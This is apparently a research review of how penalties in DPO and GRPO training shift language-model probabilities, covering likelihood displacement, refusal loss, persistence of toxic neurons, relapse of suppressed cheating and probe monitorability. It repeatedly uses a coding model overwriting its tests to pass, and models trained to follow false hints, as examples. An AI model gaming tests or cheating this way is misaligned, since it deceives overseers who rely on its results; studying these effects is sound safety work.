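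Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They strengthened or weakened the penalties on either the most likely fifth or the least likely fifth of tokens in wrong answers. Stronger penalties on likely tokens raised the model's entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it, as the softmax calculation predicts. A wrong answer contains both kinds of token, so penalising it can spread probability at one position and concentrate it at another.

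How these effects balance over many samples depends on which tokens lead to wrong answers. Let $w_k$ be the chance that an answer turns out wrong after token $k$, and let $\bar w$ be the average of this chance over all the tokens the model might choose at that position. When only wrong answers count, the average change in the token's logit is

$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,\pi_k\,(w_k - \bar w)$$

On average, the most likely token's logit falls if that token fails more often than the average choice. It rises if the token fails less often, which makes the model more certain of a better-than-average choice. When all the choices fail equally often, spreading and squeezing cancel on average, though individual updates still push in random directions. These averages assume that the model writes the answers itself. They don't prevent squeezing in DPO, where the developer can penalise an unlikely answer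 as often as it appears in the dataset.

Both groups of researchers used the difference between likely and unlikely tokens to improve training. *Beyond the Sampled Token* increases the penalty by 10 per cent when the token in the wrong answer was the model's top choice. Tang and colleagues double the penalty for the most likely fifth of tokens in wrong answers, then gradually return it to normal. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, without this step, its average score on three mathematics tests was 50.8 instead of 53.2. Both methods also change how they reward correct answers, so neither method's overall gains can be credited to the penalties alone.

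Penalising likely tokens can also do harm when the model has no good alternative. Tang and colleagues repeated the wrong-answers-only experiment on three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, as it had for Zhu and colleagues, but a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common, which is the opposite of squeezing. The added variety did not help.

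Something similar may have happened in the logic experiments in *Beyond the Sampled Token*. Qwen2.5-7B initially solved only 3.1 per cent of the puzzles in one attempt. Training on them with Zhu and colleagues' mixed method, with rewards at a tenth of their normal weight, lowered that score to 0.8 per cent, while training with GRPO raised it to 34.0 per cent. On BBH, a broader set of reasoning tasks, the mixed method reduced accuracy from 42.4 to 15.4 per cent. The paper concludes that penalties alone are not enough for hard tasks, although the method it tested included some rewards. Its own method scored 34.6 per cent on the puzzles, but only after a warm-up of 50 GRPO steps, so that comparison is not quite fair.

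Even a correct account of one update may not predict how a training run ends. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that rewards for other answers keep changing the probabilities that the next penalty acts on.

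## How a penalty spreads through shared weights

Because a network computes all its logits from the same weights, a penalty for one output also changes the probability of others. If the coding model reads a problem correctly, writes most of a working function and then overwrites the tests, a penalty for that answer also changes weights that the model uses for honest answers.

### How an update to one output moves another

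An output's gradient lists, for each weight in the network, how fast the output's log probability rises as that weight increases. To predict how a penalty on one output affects another, multiply their two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. The total is the inner product of the gradients, written with angle brackets. If a small step of size $\eta$ penalises answer $y^-$ to prompt $x'$, the log probability of any answer $y$ to any prompt $x$ changes by about

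$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),\; \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x') \big\rangle$$

If the inner product is positive, the same weight changes make both outputs more likely, so penalising one lowers the probability of both. If it is near zero, the other output's probability hardly changes, and if it is negative, the penalty raises that probability. For the penalised output itself, the formula takes the inner product of a gradient with itself, which is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. A small penalty on its own therefore cannot make the output it penalises more likely on that prompt.

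DPO combines the penalty with a push towards the preferred answer. Suppose the preferred answer's gradient has a squared length of 1, the rejected answer's has a squared length of 9, and their inner product is 1.5. In units of the step size, the preferred answer's log probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the rejected answer's by 1.5 − 9 = −7.5. Both answers become less likely, but DPO's objective still improves because it depends only on the gap between their log probabilities, which grows by 7.

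### Likelihood displacement in DPO

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred answers lose probability while the training objective improves. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They tested it in a very simple setting, where each prompt contains a statement and the model says in one token whether it agrees. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

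| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other forms of "yes" |
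| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and penalised tokens had opposite meanings, probability moved to other spellings of the preferred token. When they had similar meanings, some moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. The penalised token was not among those that gained most in any of these cases.

Razin and colleagues proved that squeezing alone cannot cause likelihood displacement in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed when they attributed displacement to squeezing. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its unembedding, and the inner product of the two lists is the token's logit. If training changes only the unembeddings, a DPO step raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves all the others unchanged,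 because the side effects of the reward and the penalty cancel. The preferred token therefore cannot lose probability. The proof covers only one-token answers. In longer answers, squeezing can act on the later tokens of the rejected answer, but it can affect the preferred answer only through shared weights.

The hidden embedding makes the difference when it can also move. DPO shifts it in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Suppose each unembedding has only two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how well it works as a plain answer:

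- No is (1, 1).
- Never is (2, 0).
- Yes is (−1, 1).

Training a model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding in the direction (−1, 1). Each word's logit changes by the inner product of this direction with the word's unembedding, which is 0 for No, −2 for Never and +2 for Yes. No and Never are both negative words, but Never is more negative, so moving away from it also moves the embedding towards Yes. If Yes was already more likely than Never, No loses probability. DPO also changes the unembeddings in a way that favours No, so the outcome in a real network depends on which effect is larger.

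For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement. It adds up the hidden embeddings along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from two standard preference datasets, choosing the groups to have different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits separating the two answers, did not predict the loss.

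Shared weights also carry a penalty to other prompts. In the models that Razin and colleagues checked, the hidden embeddings of different prompts almost always had positive inner products. Their analysis of one-token answers implies that, when these products are positive, rejecting a token on one prompt also makes it less likely on others. Developers want this, because a penalty for overwriting the tests on one problem should discourage overwriting them on the next. But training on a preference pair can also make the preferred answer to another prompt less likely, even when the two preferences don't conflict, because it shifts probability on that prompt towards the pair's own preferred answer.

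### When training to refuse makes a model comply

The same researchers then tried a more realistic case, using DPO to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. If only one answer was a refusal, it was the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

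After training, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8 per cent of the training prompts, down from 80.5 per cent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts, although refusal was the training's only purpose.

For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO penalised one refusal in favour of another, as it had penalised Never in favour of No. Training moved probability away from both refusals and towards complying. Some of the remaining pairs penalised complying, but the many penalties on refusals outweighed them, so the result does not show that penalising complying makes a model comply more. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs of two refusals and the pairs of two compliant answers, and refusal rates dropped in both cases.

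Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented it but raised refusals less. DPO on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. The trouble therefore seems to have come from pairs that were too similar, not from penalties as such. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is always harmful, and note that developers have used DPO successfully for general training.

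### Near misses in GRPO

The right and wrong answers that GRPO compares often have many steps in common. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for displacement there and found a milder form, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the log probability of a correct answer or raises it by less than some small amount $\epsilon$:

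$$\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

To measure this effect, the researchers had small mathematics models write eight answers to each problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they made one GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log probability of the correct answers, and reset the model. They then repeated the procedure without the penalties. In many cases, the log probability of the correct answers rose several times as much without the penalties as with them, but for some problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it rose less without them.

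Correct answers gained least when the wrong answers to the same problem were nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. In one problem, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A correct answer listed the primes, listed the odd numbers and found nine in common. A wrong answer followed the same steps but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight. GRPO gave every token in the wrong answer the same penalty, including the correct list of primes.

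Deng and colleagues worked out how much each token in a wrong answer contributes to this effect. The contribution is large when the model's hidden embedding at that point resembles its embedding somewhere in a correct answer, and the same token comes next in both. In the primes problem, the tokens with large contributions included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". If the contexts are alike but the next tokens differ, as they do where the wrong answer makes its mistake, the contribution can be negative. Penalising that token then helps the correct answer, which may be why removing all the penalties sometimes did harm.

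GRPO makes the spread of a penalty worse on easy problems, because the only wrong answer in a group gets a large penalty and is more likely to be nearly correct.

Their remedy reduces the penalty on tokens in a wrong answer whose score exceeds a threshold and leaves the penalty on the other tokens unchanged. When they removed the penalty on the high-scoring tokens completely, correct answers gained more probability than under GRPO on every problem measured. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after full training runs.

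| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with selected penalties reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The gains are small and depend partly on a few problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the gain comes from solving one more AIME problem. The 3B model's gain comes almost entirely from the two smallest tests, and its score fell on two of the others. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without penalties gave an average of 39.8, lower than ordinary GRPO's. So the penalties helped overall, even though they held back some correct answers.

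### Collapse in search agents

Displacement may do more damage over a long training run. A search agent is a model that writes queries, reads the results and searches again before it answers. Training such agents with GRPO often ends in a sudden collapse in performance. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes this collapse to a "death spiral", in which displacement makes the model less confident in its answers. Its low-confidence answers then spread probability over more tokens, which causes further displacement.

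The evidence comes from two versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Between training steps 120 and 140, a single GRPO update lowered the probability of the correct answers on more than half of the sampled questions. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, whereas squeezing would have lowered it. The timing fits the proposed spiral, but a model that was breaking down for another reason might also become less certain and give correct answers less probability.

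*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists rival explanations from other researchers, including numerical errors, training runs that stray from familiar text, and rewards that are too sparse over many turns. It also describes the remedy for the spiral, which is to add a term to the training objective that stops answers with a zero or positive advantage from losing probability.

### When rewards raise a penalised action

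Rewards also spread through shared weights, so rewarding a good output can make a similar bad one more likely. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, use this to explain why agents keep some bad habits, such as repeating an action that has just failed.

The usual explanation is that the agent sometimes succeeds in spite of the repetition, and the reward for success then reinforces every step on the way. But the agent also repeats itself in runs that fail, and Liu and colleagues show that the failures should count for more. Let $q$ be the probability of the flawed action and $r$ the amount by which it raises the risk of failure. If the action is otherwise unrelated to how the run is going, and one leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its expected advantage is

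$$-\,r\,q\,(1-q)$$

On average, GRPO penalises a flawed action unless the agent always takes it or it does no harm. The paper also shows that squeezing cannot protect a flawed action in the long run. Penalties on a worse action may raise its probability for a while, but they raise the probability of good actions more.

Liu and colleagues' own explanation is gradient coupling. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, each prompt differs from the previous one by little more than the latest observation, and the agent has few actions to choose from. Opening a drawer may be right at one step and pointless at the next, when the drawer is already open. When they updated a model on one step, the probabilities at other steps changed noticeably, particularly where the agent took the same action after a different prompt. So rewarding the agent for opening the drawer at the right time can also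 make it more likely to try again when the drawer is already open.

They model this leak as a constant upward push $c$ on the flawed action, opposed by the penalty on that action. The penalty is strongest when the action's probability $q$ is 0.5 and weakens as $q$ approaches 1, because GRPO compares each action's reward with an average, and an action the agent nearly always takes largely determines that average. They call probabilities below one half the "safe regime" and those above it the "danger zone".

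However, the boundary depends on how harmful the action is. Suppose the action raises the risk of failure by 40 percentage points and the push is 0.06. The penalty then balances the push when the action's probability is about 18 or 82 per cent. If the probability starts below 82 per cent, it settles near 18 per cent; if it starts higher, it climbs towards 100 per cent. If the action raises the risk by only 20 points, the penalty never exceeds 0.05, so the probability climbs from any starting point. Minor mistakes such as repetition are therefore the most likely to become more common despite the penalty, even in the supposedly safe regime.

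In practice, the push on a good action's flawed neighbour weakens as the agent gets better at choosing the good action, because that action's advantage shrinks. In the training runs, the agent chose some bad actions more consistently at first, then less consistently once it was choosing good ones consistently. Some bad actions remained entrenched, and the share of repetitions that the agent made in at least five trials out of ten rose.

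Liu and colleagues argue that Deng and colleagues' remedy suits agents poorly. The tokens that right and wrong answers share are often harmless steps in a mathematics problem, but in an agent's reasoning they are often the plan or the action itself, so sparing them nearly removes the penalty. Liu and colleagues instead trained the model to judge whether an action was good or bad alongside its main task, so that its hidden embeddings for good and bad actions would move apart. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, average success on ALFWorld rose from 80.8 to 86.5 per cent, and on unfamiliar kinds of task from 69.7 to 81.5 per cent.

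Part of the gain may come from the larger model that supplied some of the judgements, or from the warnings about common mistakes that the method adds to the prompt. Still, the model learned more about bad actions and did better at its tasks. Someone who thinks that penalties teach might worry that this knowledge would make bad actions more prominent.

### Weaker penalties for rare answers

DPO can keep penalising a rejected answer long after the model has stopped writing it. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the penalty according to how unlikely the answer already is. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO objective by a gate:

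$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected answer. At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99, so the penalty has almost its full weight. The weight falls to a half at $s = 0.1$ and to about 2 per cent at $s = 0.02$. A second version uses the answer's least likely tokens instead, and never reduces the weight below about 44 per cent.

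Pythia-410M, a small open model, was trained on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The table gives the changes in log probability after training with the first version of the gate.

| Answers | DPO | DPO with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −11.90 | +1.17 |
| Rejected | −26.35 | −7.31 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 | −1.42 |

Under ordinary DPO, the preferred answers became about 150,000 times less likely. Because small losses multiply along an answer, this is a loss of only about 11 per cent per token over 100 tokens. Unrelated answers lost even more probability than the rejected ones, while the model's most likely output became more likely. With the gate, preferred answers became slightly more likely and unrelated ones slightly less likely. The rejected answers still became about 1,500 times less likely, so most of the extra suppression under ordinary DPO was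 unnecessary for making them rare.

The weaker penalty is only part of the reason. The gate also slows the growth of the gap between the answers, which keeps up DPO's weight on the pair, so the push towards the preferred answer lasts longer. Cal-DPO, an earlier method that aims for a fixed target instead of an ever larger gap, also raised the preferred answers, by 1.03, without the gate.

The size of the problem varied greatly between models. On the same dataset, DPO lowered the preferred answers by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. With the gate, the preferred answers gained in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Mouiche and Bahi also had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judge the models' answers, and they chose those from gated training in 52 to 69 per cent of cases. The comparison used only 30 prompts and no human judges, so it is unclear how much users would notice.

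### Which outputs become more likely

A small penalty always pushes its own output down, so a penalised output can become more likely only if other updates push it up. Likelihood displacement in DPO cannot make the rejected answer in the affected pair more likely. If the preferred answer loses probability and the gap between the two still grows, the rejected answer must have lost a larger fraction of its probability. Other outputs gain instead, such as different spellings of the preferred answer or, in the worst cases, its opposite.

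The repeated actions in agents are the clearest exception. GRPO penalised them on average, yet some became more frequent because similar good actions were rewarded. Without the penalty, nothing would counteract the effect of those rewards. Mouiche and Bahi report a smaller exception with LLaMA-7B. The log probability of rejected answers rose by 0.15 after DPO with extra preliminary training, and by 0.27 with the gate, which weakens the penalty.

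These effects therefore give little support to the idea that penalising a behaviour draws a model towards it. If the coding model made honest mistakes more often after being penalised for overwriting its tests, or began cheating in another way, shared weights could explain the change. If overwriting itself became more common, the first thing to check would be whether training had rewarded something similar, such as legitimate edits to a test file.

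## Whether a penalised behaviour stays stored in the network

The coding model may still be able to overwrite its tests even if it never does so in a long series of trials. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes models from three families that had failed certain factual questions in all 128 attempts. When the models then trained on these questions by reinforcement learning, their average reward rose steadily from near zero. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces, so the models must already have been able to produce at least some of the right answers, though too rarely for them to appear in 128 attempts.

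Nobody had penalised those answers, but a penalised behaviour could be just as rare and just as recoverable, which would count against the view that penalties remove behaviours. "Still stored" can mean three things. The network may have contained the behaviour before the penalties and kept it. The penalties may have added knowledge that the network lacked, or they may have strengthened the behaviour, so that it returns more easily than it would have without them. There is good evidence that networks keep much of what training suppresses, and one small experiment shows that penalties can add knowledge. Nobody seems to have shown that penalties strengthen a behaviour, and the indirect evidence weakly suggests otherwise.

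### Toxic neurons after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less abusive, and then examined what had changed inside it. A transformer contains layers of simple units called neurons, in addition to its attention layers. Each neuron activates when the network's internal state resembles a particular pattern, called its key vector. The neuron then adds another pattern, its value vector, to that state, which makes some next tokens more likely.

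To find the neurons that contribute to toxic output, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal state as input, to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe was 94 per cent accurate. They then picked out the neurons whose value vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the network's final state cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

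DPO on about 6,000 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations reduced the toxicity score to 0.208, measured on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse. Lee and colleagues found that the weights had barely changed. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the network, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The toxic neurons were still there but were less active, because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state away from the patterns that activate them.

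As a check, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons easier to activate. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. The close match with the original 0.453 is only limited evidence, because the same edit might have made the original model more toxic too. But the edit could only work because the neurons still promoted toxic text. The suppression was also fairly shallow in the model's outputs. The original model's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swear word. After DPO, the most likely word was "work", but the swear word was still third.

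Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this account was incomplete. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set the activity of chosen neurons to its average level after DPO. If DPO works by making the toxic neurons less active, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives the toxicity scores.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
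|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons move the internal state away from toxicity, and the others move it closer. The four groups in the last column contain only neurons that moved it away, which is probably why changing them sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did. These neurons became less active if their value vectors point towards toxicity and more active if they point away from it.

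This revision changes the explanation of where the suppression comes from, but it is not evidence that DPO erased anything. Yang and colleagues also found that training barely changed the value vectors. But the "anti-toxic" neurons became more active, which suggests that DPO works partly by promoting an alternative and not only by blocking the old behaviour. DPO rewards harmless text as well as penalising toxic text, so neither study can separate the effects of the reward and the penalty.

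DPO can also leave internal directions nearly unchanged when it trains other behaviours. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) describes a model that DPO trained to answer from a supplied text. The model's score rose from 0.577 to 0.932 in the first fifth of training, while the internal direction associated with using the text barely changed (its cosine similarity with the original direction stayed at about 0.98).

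### Outputs change long before knowledge fades

A suppressed behaviour might remain only because training stops too early. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar they controlled. In one version, the grammar had four levels and six ways to expand each symbol. They trained small transformers on the full language, then continued training on text that used only three of the six. This second stage left out the other three rules but did not explicitly penalise them.

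The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, which had made up half of their output. To test whether the models could still process these rules, Luo and colleagues gave them text containing deleted rules and measured how well they predicted a continuation that used only the remaining ones. For a long time, the predictions stayed close to the best possible. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training than it had taken to change the models' output.

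The output changed because successive updates pushed the weights in a consistent direction, whereas the understanding faded because random variation between updates slowly moved the weights around. With Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, a consistent push moves a weight a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, but random pushes move it only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the output change in a third as many steps and the understanding fade in a ninth as many. The results at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

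In another test, the researchers changed the training objective so that it ignored tokens whose logits were already far below the highest one. This stopped the deleted rules from becoming even rarer, but the models' understanding of them faded as quickly as before. So pushing down outputs that were already rare had not helped remove the knowledge behind them. If explicit penalties work the same way, a developer who keeps penalising a rare behaviour may make it rarer without making it harder to recover.

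Luo and colleagues also trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately when they reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much more slowly when they reintroduced it later. It is less certain that the representation outlasts the behaviour in larger models, since this happened only in some cases with two code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

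How long the knowledge survives depends on the training method. When Luo and colleagues added a pull towards the original weights, the deleted rules faded more slowly or not at all, while weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, could make them fade sooner. DPO and many reinforcement methods include a term that discourages the model from straying far from its original outputs, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this term explains why their model's weights changed so little. The term might also help preserve suppressed behaviours, although it acts on the model's outputs rather than directly on its weights.

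These results do not depend on penalties, since Luo and colleagues only left material out. Finding a suppressed behaviour inside a penalised model therefore does not show that the penalty put it there or kept it there.

### How quickly a suppressed behaviour returns

Further training can show how available a suppressed behaviour still is. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on models that the researchers had first taught to misbehave.

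Researchers taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following false hints in the prompt. After this training, the hints led the model to the wrong answer on 70.3 per cent of the questions it answered correctly without a hint, up from 26.1 per cent before. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to 29.5 per cent of unrelated questions.

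They then suppressed the behaviours in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, with no explicit penalty. For hinted questions, GRPO gave +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. In the second case, it used an alignment score from another model. The researchers' own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO in which some answers begin with the opening of a cheating or harmful answer. The model continues from there, and PEARL rewards it for recovering and penalises it for carrying on. The table gives the percentage of bad answers at each stage.

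| Stage | Fine-tuning on good answers | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints: after suppression | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Hints: after 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
| Hints: after 6,000 unrelated examples | 11.1 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Harmful answers: after suppression | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Harmful answers: after 18,000 insecure-code examples | 14.8 | 6.3 | below 2 |

If penalties made a behaviour more available, the models trained with GRPO should have relapsed faster than those that only imitated good answers. With hints, both started at about 6 per cent and returned to about 36 per cent. With harmful answers, the GRPO model relapsed much less. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to a fair test of whether penalties strengthen a behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. GRPO also rewards good answers, and in the harmful-answer case it began with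 a short round of imitation.

PEARL's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that more exposure to a bad behaviour during training makes it persist. PEARL's training contains more bad text than GRPO's, yet the behaviour usually came back more slowly. In the harmful-answer case, GRPO remained less durable even when it sampled as many answers as PEARL, so the bad openings seem to help. However, PEARL's updates apply only to the model's continuation, so the method does not penalise the openings directly. In one exception to PEARL's advantage, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on good answers lasted better than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples.

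GRPO alone did not suppress hint-following in Qwen3-4B. The rate was 71.9 per cent before and 74.8 per cent after, a rise well within the variation between runs. According to He and colleagues, GRPO failed because too few of the sampled answers resisted the hints, leaving little contrast within each group to learn from. Training the same model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then reduced the rate to 5.2 per cent. Further training can therefore remove a behaviour that penalties left in place, as well as bring back one that they suppressed.

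Unrelated training can itself increase a behaviour, so a relapse after such training does not always mean that the old behaviour was still stored in the network. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied models trained to ignore misleading cues, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. Cue-following rose in all of them, but it also rose in the original model. After subtracting that rise, the paper found no clear relapse in its Gemma models, although the results for Llama were more ambiguous. The same effect could explain part of the rise from 6.6 to 12.4 per cent in He and colleagues' GRPO model. Even after that rise, the model followed hints less than half as often as GPT-OSS-20B had before it was trained to cheat.

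Results from He and colleagues also allow a rough comparison of first learning with relearning. They used 2,000 examples, four-fifths of them with hints, to raise hint-following in the original model from 26.1 to 70.3 per cent. After suppression by GRPO, another 2,000 cheating examples raised it from 6.6 to 36.3 per cent. In log-odds, the scale logits use, the increases are similar, at 1.9 and 2.1. So there is little sign that cheating was easier to learn the second time. The training settings may have differed, and the researchers did not design the experiment for this comparison.

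A penalised behaviour may also persist in the model's outputs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that looks for unwanted behaviours during training and penalises each one it finds. The most common behaviours became much rarer but persisted at low rates until training ended, while less common ones disappeared within a few steps. A model trained without the penalties exploited the same behaviours heavily, and one could spread to most of its answers. Persistence at a low rate is therefore poor evidence that the penalty was sustaining the behaviour.

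### Passwords that a model saw only with penalties

The models had all these behaviours before anyone suppressed them. To test whether a penalty can add knowledge, Roger made up passwords that a model could not have learned beforehand, each with 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26 tokens. He trained the small model Pythia-160M to treat the passwords differently depending on whether the word "regular" or "reverse" came before them.

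| Kind of password | After "regular" | After "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never repeated | Trained to write it | No training |
| Useful | Penalised | Trained to write it |
| Held-out | Penalised | No training |

There were 2,560 penalised passwords. In the main experiment 5 per cent of them, or 128, were held-out and the rest were useful. The training had three phases:

1. Roger trained the model on random passwords after "regular", until it predicted them as well as is possible without memorising any, which means giving each correct token a probability of one in 26.
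2. He ran DPO on pairs in which a random password was preferred to a penalised one, again after "regular". To make the penalised passwords extremely unlikely, the model had to memorise them.
3. He trained the model to write the useful passwords after "reverse", while continuing both earlier kinds of training.

The held-out passwords, which the model had been trained only to avoid, test whether the knowledge generalises. The model might learn from the useful passwords to produce, after "reverse", the text it avoids after "regular". If so, the held-out passwords should also become more likely after "reverse".

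In the third phase, the model was slightly more likely than chance to write held-out passwords. At the best moment, it gave each correct token a probability of about 4.3 per cent instead of 3.8, which is 13 per cent above chance. This makes a whole 16-token password about seven times as likely as chance, though the odds against writing it are still several billion trillion to one. The effect was consistent over eight runs (p < 0.0003). Choosing the best moment biases the result upwards, so Roger applied the same measure to random passwords, which stayed slightly below chance.

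The effect depended on several conditions:

- The second half of the network had to be frozen in the second phase, so that the model stored the passwords in its earlier layers. If the final layer had stored them simply as low scores, a new context could not have made use of them.
- The model needed the two prefixes to distinguish the contexts.
- Fewer than a quarter of the penalised passwords could be held-out.
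- The third phase had to reward the other penalised passwords after "reverse". Nothing suggests that held-out passwords would have surfaced without this.

Even then, only some Pythia models showed the effect. The held-out passwords rose above chance only temporarily during the third phase, and these models did not come to write them consistently.

Still, the model must have learned something about the held-out passwords from the penalties, because it had no other source of information about them. Without the penalties, it could not have done better than chance. The experiment doesn't show that penalties store text better than other kinds of training, or that the passwords became more likely in the context where he penalised them.

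He expected long runs of reinforcement learning from human feedback to have the same effect, since DPO has the same objective in theory. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO does. More fundamentally, Pythia would almost never write one of these passwords by chance, let alone the 60 times each appeared in the training data, so ordinary reinforcement learning would rarely have one to penalise. The risk is more realistic when developers collect bad examples, such as leaked passwords or security flaws, and repeatedly train on them.

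He presents the experiment as a worst case and makes no claim about what happens in practice. He also says it is not evidence for the "Waluigi effect", the hypothesis that teaching a language model to follow a rule makes the model more likely to break that rule. That hypothesis concerns behaviour the model learned before the penalties, whereas the held-out passwords were new to it.

### Whether penalties make a behaviour easier to decode

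If penalties made a behaviour more prominent inside the network, a probe should detect it more easily afterwards. So far, researchers have mostly shown the weaker result that the behaviour remains detectable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which a probe refitted after reinforcement learning could still separate cheating code from honest code. In another study it cites, a refitted probe kept its accuracy after GRPO, but the direction it relied on had rotated.

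When training rotates the direction that encodes some information, an old probe can fail even though the information is still there. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a probe fitted before training eventually stopped flagging harmful answers, but a newly fitted one could still distinguish them from harmless ones. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the direction separating reasoning from memorisation after GRPO had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with the original. If a probe stops flagging a penalised behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that the penalties have erased it. Needing to refit the probe also doesn't show that they have strengthened the behaviour.

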